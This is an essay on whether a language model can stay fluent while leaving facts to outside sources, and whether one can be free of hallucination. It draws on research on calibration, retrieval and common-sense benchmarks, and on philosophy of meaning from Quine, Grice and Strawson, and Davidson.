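# Can a language model be fluent without knowing facts, and can one be free of hallucination?

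## The two proposals and the concepts they depend on

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which use those probabilities to write answers one word at a time. These models write fluently and hold a great deal of information about the world, but they sometimes state falsehoods just as fluently. Two proposals respond to this problem. One is to build a model that handles language well but stores no facts, and relies on an outside source for them. The other is to build a model that people can rely on never to state a falsehood. Each proposal has supporters, as well as critics who think it impossible.

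### How facts get into a language model

The basic operation is next-word prediction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define it as splitting the probability of a text into one probability per word, each depending on the words before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris".

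These probabilities come out of a long calculation over a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights or parameters. Small models have a few hundred million weights, and the largest have a trillion or more. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next a little more probable. This procedure lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P(x) over the training texts x. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity penalizes a badly predicted date in the same way as a badly predicted preposition,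 so a model without facts would score worse even if its grammar were perfect.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant using example conversations, human ratings and rewards for correct answers. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been surprised by how little this takes. He said that a short round of further training on conversations changes the model's style, while the knowledge from pretraining stays.

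This procedure does not separate grammar from facts. To predict "her" in "She lost it and was completely out of her mind", an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model has to match the pronoun to the subject. To complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it needs the date. The same formula scores both predictions, and the same algorithm adjusts the same weights after both. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model in pretraining sees only examples of fluent language, without labels that mark statements as true or false.

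Grammar and facts form different patterns in the training data. Pronoun agreement recurs in millions of sentences, and the many small adjustments to the weights add up to a rule that also works on new sentences. No rule predicts a person's birthday, so the weights can only memorise it, and they have little room for that. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, has roughly 0.07 bits of weights for each token. Karpathy calls what the model retains a "hazy recollection" of the training documents.

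A model can use text in its input much more easily than information stored in its weights. In Karpathy's example, a model asked about a book will often get the contents roughly right from its weights, but it does much better with the full chapter in its input. Retrieval fetches text from an outside source and places it in the input, as when a chatbot looks up today's exchange rate on the web before answering a question about it.

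### What counts as a hallucination

A promise never to state falsehoods concerns "hallucination" in the sense of a plausible false statement presented as true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in day-month form, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong.

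The word "hallucination" has had other meanings, which still cause confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying automatic summarization then used it for any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. It came to mean false claims about the world only as models began to answer general questions. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), keeps both senses, distinguishing factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the text the model received.

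Liu and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, but a model summarizing it writes that the company exceeded them, which is unfaithful to the text. In the second, a model with no document to consult is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami. That answer is false about the world, because the winner was Jon Fosse.

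A model's reply can be true and still contradict the text it was given. For example, the input might contain the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the model, asked where Holmes lives, might reply that he is a fictional character with no real address. A reply can also be faithful to the text but false, which matters more for reliability. A perfect summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, so a system that never strays from its sources is only as accurate as they are.

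To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues want every test of hallucination to specify what counts as the true state of affairs, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims of unknown status don't count, whereas the survey's category of factuality hallucination also includes statements that look factual but that nobody can verify. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination under one definition but not the other, and two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

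### Abstention, coverage and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday. Coverage is the share of questions that a system does answer, so one that answers 48 out of 100 has a coverage of 48%. OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and they show why a single accuracy score leaves out so much. The coverage column and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

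| Model | Abstained | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 48% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 99% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it also gave almost three times as many false answers because it guessed where the other model declined to answer. Neither model is close to reliable on this test. Even the one that declined more often was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave.

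To abstain at the right moments, a system needs a calibrated estimate of its own chance of being right. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. On days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast is little help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration also makes the number of errors predictable without reducing it to zero. A calibrated model that is 90% confident in each of a thousand answers will still get about a hundred of them wrong.

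### A small model that looks things up

The proposal for a model without facts has an academic version and an engineer's version. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) present the academic version in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*. They define a Fundamental Language Model as one that keeps linguistic competence and leaves factual retrieval to external tools. Their account of linguistic competence comes from the Council of Europe's framework for language learners. It covers vocabulary, grammar, and the ability to understand and produce meaningful text, which includes resolving ambiguity and recognising a paraphrase. They also want the model to reason over a supplied passage. To support their proposal, they compare models of different sizes and find that recall of facts grows faster with size than skill with language does.

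Karpathy's proposal is the "cognitive core". Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates his post on it to 27 June 2025 and describes a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time on every personal computer. In the interview with Patel, he argued that pretraining does two unrelated things. It picks up knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let a model solve problems and learn from its input. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits. He guesses that about a billion parameters could be enough, though he says such a model could be as much as 20 years away.

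Karpathy wants the core to keep strategies for solving problems and "the algorithms for thought" as well as language. He also expects it to recognise when it lacks a fact and look it up. Removing facts would not obviously give it this separate ability.

Both versions allow the model some factual knowledge. Collado-Montañez and colleagues propose minimising reliance on memorised facts, but concede that metaphors, cultural references and technical terms often require knowledge of the world. Karpathy told Patel that "you want the model to have some knowledge", because a model that looks up everything cannot think in its head. He would keep a basic curriculum and drop the esoteric material. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models close to this description, trained only on text filtered to the American elementary-school curriculum. Their factual knowledge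 is limited but still substantial.

In July 2024, a year before he named the core, Karpathy described the main practical obstacle to it in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He concluded that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because it would take large models to rewrite the data into a cleaner form.

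People want such a model for several reasons, the first of which is that it could be small. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke estimated in 2025 that a phone running a leading model would need about 30 seconds per token just to move the weights through memory. He asks why a program that is picking out the most important email in an inbox should have to use the weights that store the order of the kings of England. A small model would be cheap, and he adds that it would leave less power with a few large companies. It could also run on the user's own device, so private messages could stay there.

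Facts stored in a model's weights also go out of date, and correcting them takes more training, whereas anyone can edit a database in a minute. The weights may also hold personal details from the training text, or instructions for making something dangerous. A model that never stored these cannot reproduce them from memory, though it could still find them if its outside source has them. Karpathy also suspects that memory makes models worse at unfamiliar work. When he wrote a program with his own routine for coordinating several processors, the coding models he was using kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

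Collado-Montañez and colleagues hope that taking the facts out of a language model will also reduce hallucination, which they count among the faults that come largely from combining language and facts in one model.

### A model that never states a falsehood

The other proposal is a guarantee that a model never errs, which is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that it rarely errs. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it gives to the errors. A model never errs if this rate is exactly zero, and rarely errs if it is small. Engineers can estimate a small rate by testing, but no finite number of correct answers shows that the rate is zero. Showing that requires a proof, or a design that makes false outputs impossible.

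The difference matters in practice because a service that answers a billion questions a day and gets one in a million wrong still gives a thousand false answers a day. Long answers are harder to keep free of error, since every claim in them must be true. If each claim in a report has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, a report with fifty claims has only about a 60% chance of containing no errors.

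A model guaranteed not to hallucinate would be attractive because users could trust its answers without checking them. If a system is wrong one time in a hundred and users can't tell which time, they have to check every answer that matters, which can take as much work as the system saves. A doctor looking up a dose or a lawyer citing a case would therefore gain far more from eliminating the last errors than from any earlier reduction of the same size.

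The guarantee alone is easy to meet, because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. A claim that a model is reliable therefore has to state which questions it covers and how many. OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, and also that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine. These claims are consistent because an accuracy score counts an abstention as a miss. The same evidence can therefore support optimism if "reliable" means "never wrong when it answers" and pessimism if it means "always right".

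The dispute over facts also depends on the word "entirely". If fluent language requires some knowledge of the world, a model entirely without facts is impossible, but that would not rule out Karpathy's core, which includes a basic curriculum. Critics tend to attack the strict version of each proposal, while the people building systems mostly defend the looser one.

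## Where knowledge of a language ends and knowledge of facts begins

The proposal for a model without facts assumes that knowledge of a language can be separated from knowledge of the world. Some cases look clear, such as the rule that "keys" takes "are", which is part of English, and a stranger's birthday, which is a fact about the world. The taste of a lemon, the usual size of a toy box, and what people mean when they call a defeat someone's Waterloo are harder to classify. Several philosophers and linguists have argued that no boundary between the two kinds of knowledge exists in such cases. If they are right, it is unclear what a model without facts would be.

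### Evidence from the brain

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) defends a distinction between two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and regularities. Someone who has it knows that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world. It draws on capacities that are not specific to language, and the paper concentrates on four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a changing situation, and social reasoning.

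Their case rests on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. In scanning studies, it does not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or sort objects into categories. Patients with global aphasia lose nearly all their ability to speak and understand speech, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and draw on what they know about the world.

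Aphasia shows that thought can survive the loss of language, but a model without facts would have to be fluent without knowledge. Language models provide some evidence that this is possible. Researchers have given them nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair" and tested whether they expect "sleep" or "sleeps" to follow. The models do well at this in several languages, and no fact about the world could have helped them.

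Functional competence includes reasoning as well as facts, so the distinction does not exactly match Karpathy's proposal. His cognitive core would keep the reasoning and drop most of the facts, which requires separating the two within functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues report that logic and mathematics engage brain regions outside the language network, even when the problem is given in words. This is good evidence that reasoning is not part of language, but little evidence of how far reasoning can do without facts.

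Word meaning is the hardest part to place. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of individual words, and how those meanings combine, as formal competence. They count general conceptual knowledge, which people also use to make sense of pictures, as functional competence. On their account, formal competence alone would include the meaning of "lemon". The difficulty is deciding how much knowledge about lemons is part of that meaning.

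### Can anyone separate meaning from fact?

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued against the idea that some truths hold by meaning alone. Philosophers call such truths analytic; the standard example is "No bachelor is married". They call truths that depend on facts, such as "Brutus killed Caesar", synthetic. If this division held up, we could define a model without facts as one that keeps the analytic truths and loses the synthetic ones.

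Quine accepts that "No unmarried man is married" is true whatever "man" and "married" mean. "No bachelor is married" can be turned into that sentence if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, so he asks what makes two expressions synonymous. A dictionary cannot settle this, because its compilers only report the synonyms they find in use. Another proposal is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. But "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning, even though they may apply to exactly the same animals, in which case swapping them would keep ordinary statements true. Excluding such pairs requires asking whether the two expressions *necessarily* apply to the same things. Quine argues that this use of "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already understands "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

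Quine thinks it is nonsense to divide the truth of a single statement into a linguistic part and a factual part. In his view, experience tests people's beliefs only as a whole. When it contradicts them, they have some choice about which belief to give up, and even the laws of logic are open to revision. He also explains why the division is so tempting. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" meant "begat". It therefore seems that every truth can be divided this way, and that analytic truths are those whose factual part is zero.

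*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) replied that people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them, even to new statements, so the words must mark some difference. The paper then imagines two claims about a neighbor's three-year-old. If someone says that the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, the listener will not believe it but knows what would prove it. If someone says that the child is an adult, and insists that they mean it literally, the listener no longer understands the claim.

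Quine claimed that people can revise any belief. Grice and Strawson replied that giving up a belief as false is different from changing a concept, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* describes as one of their two main arguments. For example, a person who starts calling every man who lives alone a bachelor, married or not, has changed what the word means without discovering anything about bachelors.

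Agreement on new cases is good evidence that some difference exists, but not that it is the one philosophers thought they had found. Grice and Strawson admit that a plausible but mistaken theory could produce the same agreement. A model builder does not need to settle this. Even Quine grants that whether there are brick houses on Elm Street seems more a question of fact than whether there are mathematical classes, and he insists only that the difference is one of degree.

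Linguists have had a similar argument about the distinction between dictionaries and encyclopedias. In 1980 John Haiman argued that the distinction is misconceived and impossible to draw in practice. Wierzbicka (1995) disagreed in *Dictionaries vs. encyclopaedias*, arguing that evidence from language shows where to draw the line, and that this supports the idea of a mental dictionary distinct from a mental encyclopedia.

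A good example for her side, from Lehmann's *Dictionary vs. encyclopedia* (2026), is a person who has never seen a heron and knows only that it is a large bird. Lehmann regards this as purely linguistic knowledge and points out that the person could use the word without attracting attention, except among ornithologists. This should encourage anyone who wants a model with few facts, since knowing this little about a word is enough for most conversations. But "large" is already a fact about herons, so someone who shares Haiman's doubts can still ask why a heron's size belongs in the dictionary and its diet in the encyclopedia.

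The most radical attack on the boundary is Davidson's 1986 essay on verbal slips, *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*. The title is a phrase used by Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners can understand her although no dictionary gives her words that meaning. Davidson distinguishes the hearer's prior theory, which is how the hearer is prepared to interpret a speaker, from the passing theory, which is how the hearer actually interprets the words on that occasion.

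To understand each other, speaker and hearer have to share the passing theory. They cannot have learned it beforehand, because it includes uses of words that first come up in the conversation. They did learn their prior theories beforehand, but those need not match. So nothing fits the philosophers' idea of a language as something both learned in advance and shared. People move from the prior theory to the passing theory by "wit, luck, and wisdom" rather than by strict rules, and Davidson concludes that no boundary remains between mastering a language and coping with the world in general.

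Lepore and Ludwig recount the philosopher Michael Dummett's objection that this argument would undercut Davidson's own program in the philosophy of language. A more useful reply for language models starts from Davidson's account of how hearers manage. The hearer notices that the usual meaning of "epitaphs" makes no sense in the sentence, then uses the similar sound to work out that the speaker meant "epithets". Both clues come from knowing English. Davidson also grants that earlier learning is essential for arriving at a passing theory. His examples show that understanding speech takes flexibility and some sense of what people are likely to mean, but a model could have both without knowing facts such as people's birthdays.

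### Common sense

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, raised a more practical objection in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story where little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to choose. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know how big these things are, which is information that neither the grammar nor an ordinary dictionary supplies.

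Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia", and he thought this idea hardly worth discussing because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. For example, anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

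He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would pick the right meaning, and he was wrong, because today's chatbots do it easily. But they were trained on far more text than any encyclopedia contains, so their success fits his claim that translation needs knowledge of the world. His remarks offer a better defense of a small model. He says that people infer the facts about the chairs and don't store them, which means that a modest stock of knowledge and the ability to reason can replace an endless list. He was also willing to assume that sentences like his are rare in some scientific texts.

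A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, tests a similar kind of understanding. It is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase, although the grammar is the same.

The reader has to know that things fit only inside larger things, but doesn't have to know anything about trophies. "The dax doesn't fit in the blick because it is too big" is just as easy to interpret, even though "dax" and "blick" are invented. Bar-Hillel's sentence can't be interpreted with an invented noun, because nobody can tell whether a toy box would fit in a dax. Both sentences are about size and containers, but interpreting his also requires facts about particular kinds of object.

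*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests such basic knowledge with 4,374 items in 11 domains, including social relations, the properties of materials, and position in space. In one item, a piano stands in front of Ali. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's right, and if Ali turns right, it ends up on the left. A model passes if it gives each ending a higher probability after the matching beginning than after the other one. Recognizing a common sentence doesn't help, because each ending is right after one beginning and wrong after the other. The software that generates the items can also replace the names of objects with invented words.

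Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, with between 1.3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and all did worse than people overall. The models were best at social interactions and worst at spatial relations. Their accuracy also depended on surface features, such as the length of an item and how common its words were, which had little or no effect on people's accuracy. These models are far behind today's best, so the scores are out of date. But the results still show that models with a robust command of English could lack basic knowledge of left and right.

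Part of the reason is that people seldom write down what everyone can see, such as the fact that bananas are usually yellow. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to keep common sense and lose trivia, because people do write down the trivia.

### A graded scale

These examples fit more naturally on a scale than into separate categories of language and fact. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) arranges what chatbots do in levels, most of which depend on the ones below. Spelling and grammar are at the bottom, followed by making conceptual sense, then idiom and style, then telling the truth, with logic and social behavior higher up. To illustrate the difference between sense and truth, he uses the example that calling the usual color of tree leaves "slow" is grammatical but makes no sense, while calling it "orange" makes sense but is false.

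Most words in the dictionary would make nonsense after "the leaves are usually", but only the wrong colors would make a sentence that is sensible and false. This suggests that a model without facts should expect a color there without knowing which one, just as it should expect a date after "was born on".

The scale below starts with grammar, as Broersen's does, but divides knowledge of the world more finely. It runs from knowledge that helps with many sentences to knowledge that helps with very few.

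| Kind of knowledge | Test sentence | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rules | The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table. | "Are" goes with "keys", not with "cabinet" |
| Word meanings | No bachelor is married. | A bachelor is an unmarried man |
| General relations | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. | Things fit only inside larger things |
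| Common sense about objects | The box was in the pen. | The usual sizes of toy boxes, pens and playpens |
| Social conventions | You're 15, you can't go to a bar. | Many places keep minors out of bars |
| Cultural references | The bank's offer came like Blücher at Waterloo. | Blücher's army arrived late and decided the battle |
| Encyclopedic facts | Brutus killed Caesar. | An event in Roman history |
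| Private or local facts | There are brick houses on Elm Street. | What one particular street looks like |

Quine's picture of knowledge gives a similar order. He describes beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street is near the edge, because a single look could overturn it. Logic is near the center, where people revise their beliefs only with great reluctance. Quine used this picture to argue against a boundary, but it still places some beliefs much closer to the edge than others.

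Where a sentence falls between knowledge of language and knowledge of facts also depends on the reader. Many people know "to meet one's Waterloo" as a set phrase for a final defeat but could not say who fought there. They understand the phrase through their knowledge of the language. But no dictionary entry for "Waterloo" explains the metaphor about the bank's offer. To understand it, the reader must know that Blücher's Prussian army reached the battlefield late in the day and turned the battle against Napoleon.

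A model that lacked this fact could look up the unfamiliar name. "The box was in the pen" contains only everyday words, so nothing in it would prompt a search. Common sense may therefore be harder to move into an outside source than historical facts, even though each piece of common sense seems simpler.

### Fluent speech as knowledge decays

Semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that mainly damages the temporal lobes, is a natural test of whether people can stay fluent after losing knowledge of the world. Mahowald and colleagues report that patients can still speak but struggle with tasks that depend on world knowledge, such as the fact that pumpkins are typically orange. They struggle even when the task uses pictures instead of words, so the problem goes beyond finding the right word.

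These patients' speech is typically fluent, grammatical and well pronounced, but as the disease advances, they replace specific nouns with vaguer ones. A patient might call a heron a bird, later an animal, and eventually a thing. In the early stages, patients can usually still do sums, find their way around and remember recent events in their own lives.

This supports the claim that grammar does not depend on a full stock of knowledge about the world. But fluent speech is much less useful to someone who can no longer say what a pumpkin is. These patients lose common concepts while they may still remember what they did yesterday, whereas the cognitive core Karpathy has in mind would keep the concepts and drop particular facts.

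The comparison is also limited because the patients learned to speak while they were healthy and their knowledge of the world was intact. Their speech shows that people can stay fluent after losing much of that knowledge, but a language model trained without facts would have to become fluent without ever having had it.

### Why a blurred boundary can still be useful

The lack of a sharp line between language and facts does not rule out a useful separation. As Grice and Strawson point out at the start of their reply to Quine, criticizing a distinction for its borderline cases does not amount to rejecting it. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but the three-year-old in their example is clearly not an adult. Many countries set the legal age at 18 because courts and shopkeepers need a rule, and the rule works even though people hardly change on their eighteenth birthday.

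Quine's objection goes beyond borderline cases, since he denies that a single statement has a separate factual part. But someone building a model doesn't have to split each statement in two. They only have to decide which knowledge the weights should hold, and a difference of degree is enough for that. White takes this view of language software in *Lexical and World Knowledge*, arguing that the task can determine where to draw the line. A program that corrects verb agreement could include only the knowledge near the top of the scale, while one that translates children's stories needs facts about playpens.

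The unclear boundary between word meanings and facts matters most for the strict version of the proposal, a model with no knowledge of the world at all. Such a model would have to keep word meanings and drop all other knowledge, and Haiman and Bar-Hillel found problems with separating the two. Any dividing line there will either remove knowledge that ordinary sentences require or keep some that looks like fact. Encyclopedic facts are easier to separate, because many contain names, dates and numbers that software can mark automatically. Karpathy's core keeps a basic curriculum, so it needs only this easier separation.

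Two kinds of knowledge can be clearly different and still be hard to separate in a trained network, where the same weights may serve both. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that developers can either build the parts separately, for example by pairing a language model with a memory module, or design the training so that specialized parts emerge. They think building in the separation is perhaps the safest route to a model that uses language as people do, though they accept that a system without separate parts could in principle behave the same way.

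## The argument that a model with no facts could do no useful work

A model could be fluent without facts and still be useless. The argument for this has five premises:

1. To do useful work for people, a model has to interpret their requests.
2. Interpreting a request draws on facts that the request leaves out.
3. A model can look up a missing fact only if it knows what to look for.
4. Judging whether a retrieved page is right takes prior knowledge.
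5. Models learn to reason from concrete cases, and the ability may not survive the removal of those cases.

If all five hold, a model with no facts could do no useful work, even with a search engine.

The first premise has exceptions. A program that corrects verb agreement does the same job on every text, so it has no requests to interpret. But people mostly want an assistant that can handle requests its developers did not foresee, which requires interpreting them.

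### A call to Auckland

Suppose a user in Lisbon asks an assistant, "Is it too late to call my sister in Auckland?" It is ten o'clock on a Saturday morning in December. Auckland is 13 hours ahead, so it is 11 p.m. there, and a good answer is that it's probably too late unless the sister stays up late. The answer depends on these facts:

| Fact | How the model can get it |
|---|---|
| A call makes a phone ring, which can wake a sleeping person | Must know it before any lookup |
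| Most people sleep at night and dislike calls that wake them | Must know it before any lookup |
| "Too late" refers to the time of day where the sister is | Must know it before any lookup |
| Clocks in distant places show different times | Must know it before any lookup |
| A clock tool or a web search can supply the time in a city | Must know it before any lookup, or read it in its instructions |
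| Auckland is a city in New Zealand | Can look it up |
| It is 11 p.m. in Auckland | Can look it up |
| It is 10 a.m. in Lisbon, and Auckland is 13 hours ahead | Can look it up, but needs it only if it can't find Auckland's time directly |
| When this particular sister goes to bed | Has to ask the user, or find it in notes from earlier conversations |

A model without the first four facts would have no reason to search for them. "Auckland" is the only unusual word in the question, and looking it up would return information about a city in New Zealand, with nothing about sleep. The model might then check the user's own clock, find that it is ten in the morning, and reply that it isn't late.

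The facts that the model must already know all concern people, phones and clocks in general, and belong with common sense and social conventions on the graded scale of knowledge. The facts it can look up are mostly about particular places and times. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It calls knowledge "factual" if it concerns a named thing, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency, and "domain-general" if it doesn't, such as arithmetic or the concept of an election.

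So a model with no facts can't answer the request, but a model that knows a few can answer it with one lookup. Looking up the time is also safer than remembering the difference, because Portugal and New Zealand change their clocks on different dates. The gap is 13 hours in December, 11 in July, and 12 for a few weeks in between.

### Supplying the missing facts in the input

The facts that a request leaves out can come from the model's instructions rather than its weights. Developers could include a few sentences about phones, sleep and clocks in the instructions sent with every request, and the model could then answer the question about Auckland.

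The next request would need different sentences. If someone asks whether they can leave the shopping in the car while they see a film, a useful answer depends on the facts that ice cream melts and that parked cars get hot. Software could pick the right sentences for each request, but it would need the same knowledge to interpret the request. Developers could instead put a long primer on everyday life in front of every request. That might work, but the facts would then be stored in the primer, and a model that always comes with such a primer is hardly a model with no facts.

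Specific facts work much better when placed in the input. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. The models could learn to give everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy, but they could not reliably identify whether Anya's was even-numbered unless they first wrote "October". Comparing two people was just as hard. When the attribute being compared had 100 possible values, the models did barely better than chance, even after 2.5 million training examples.

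These results are from 2023, and current models routinely write out their steps before answering. But the results show that a fact in the weights can be of little use to a model until it has put the fact into words. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) similarly reports that when recent models reason before answering factual questions, part of the benefit comes from related facts they recall along the way. When the researchers took a short list of those facts from the reasoning, put it in the input and switched the reasoning off, the model kept most of the benefit. A model without facts would need an outside source to supply the list.

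### Searching without recognising the names

A model can often start a search with the words of the request and use the first page it finds to choose the next search. Gu and colleagues designed experiments to test how well this works when the names are meaningless to the model.

They took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote two matching sets of more than 6,000 encyclopedia pages. One set uses real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The questions match too. One asks whom Ryan Reynolds's birthplace (Vancouver) was named after, and its counterpart asks the same about the birthplace of Derek Veylan (Metronis).

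In the invented world, a model can still use its general knowledge, but nothing it has memorised about particular people and places helps. A cognitive core would be in a similar position. The scores below are for GPT-5-mini and measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of its answers match the correct ones.

| What the model could use | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory alone | 21.6 | 0.2 |
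| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 |
| Several searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 |
| Ten supplied pages, including all the relevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 |

When the model was given the right pages, not knowing the names did not lower its score. All four models in this comparison did slightly or clearly better with invented names, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the absence of distracting memories. When the model had to find the pages itself with a single search, invented names halved its score. Searching several times, with reasoning in between, recovered much of the loss. Some of the remaining gap comes from the search tool, which itself used GPT-5-mini to index the pages and found fewer of the right ones when the names were invented.

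In a second test, models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, and the disadvantage was harder to remove. GPT-5-mini reached its target in 52% of attempts with real names and 31% with invented ones, even though it could read every page it visited. With real names, models took shortcuts. One model, trying to reach the page about the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited so far mentioned Belgium.

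So knowing what to look for does make searching more effective, but the premise is the stronger claim that a model can't find what it doesn't already know to look for. GPT-5-mini had no knowledge of the invented names and still found many of the answers.

### Judging what comes back

Suppose the assistant searches for the time in Auckland and finds a travel blog from July that says Auckland is 11 hours ahead of Lisbon. That was true in July, but in December an 11-hour difference gives 9 p.m. instead of the correct 11 p.m., and the assistant might tell the user it is fine to call. To catch the mistake, the model needs to know that clocks change during the year and that a page can be out of date. This is again general knowledge, and the model can use it without remembering the correct difference.

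Knowing the particular fact would help as well. A model that has memorised the capital of France can detect a page's mistake about it without opening a second page to compare. But the models tested so far rely on memory inconsistently. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) examined how 31 models choose between what they have memorised and a contradictory statement in the input, using world capitals and five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Yet rewording the question, which gives no good reason to trust or distrust a page, could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, and unrelated prose could have much the same effect as text that supported the statement.

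The premise is therefore right that an entirely ignorant model could not judge sources, since it would not know that pages can be old, biased or mistaken. A model that does know this can often compare sources instead of remembering the answer. It will still do worse than a model that remembers the answer if every page it finds repeats the same error.

### Does memorised knowledge help or hinder reasoning?

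The last premise is the most serious threat to the cognitive core, because a search engine can't supply an ability to reason. Karpathy suspects that memory makes models worse at unfamiliar work, partly because of a comparison with people that he described to Patel. People's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns, while a language model can learn a random string of characters after seeing it once or twice and so has less need to look for them.

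He also blames the training data. A random document from a pretraining set is usually junk, such as a list of stock symbols, and he thinks big models spend most of their capacity on memorising it. In the 2024 post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy expects one model after another to rewrite this data until it becomes a "perfect training set", which would make even a model the size of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, strong by 2024 standards. Such a model might score a little lower on a general exam because it would not have memorised all of its chemistry.

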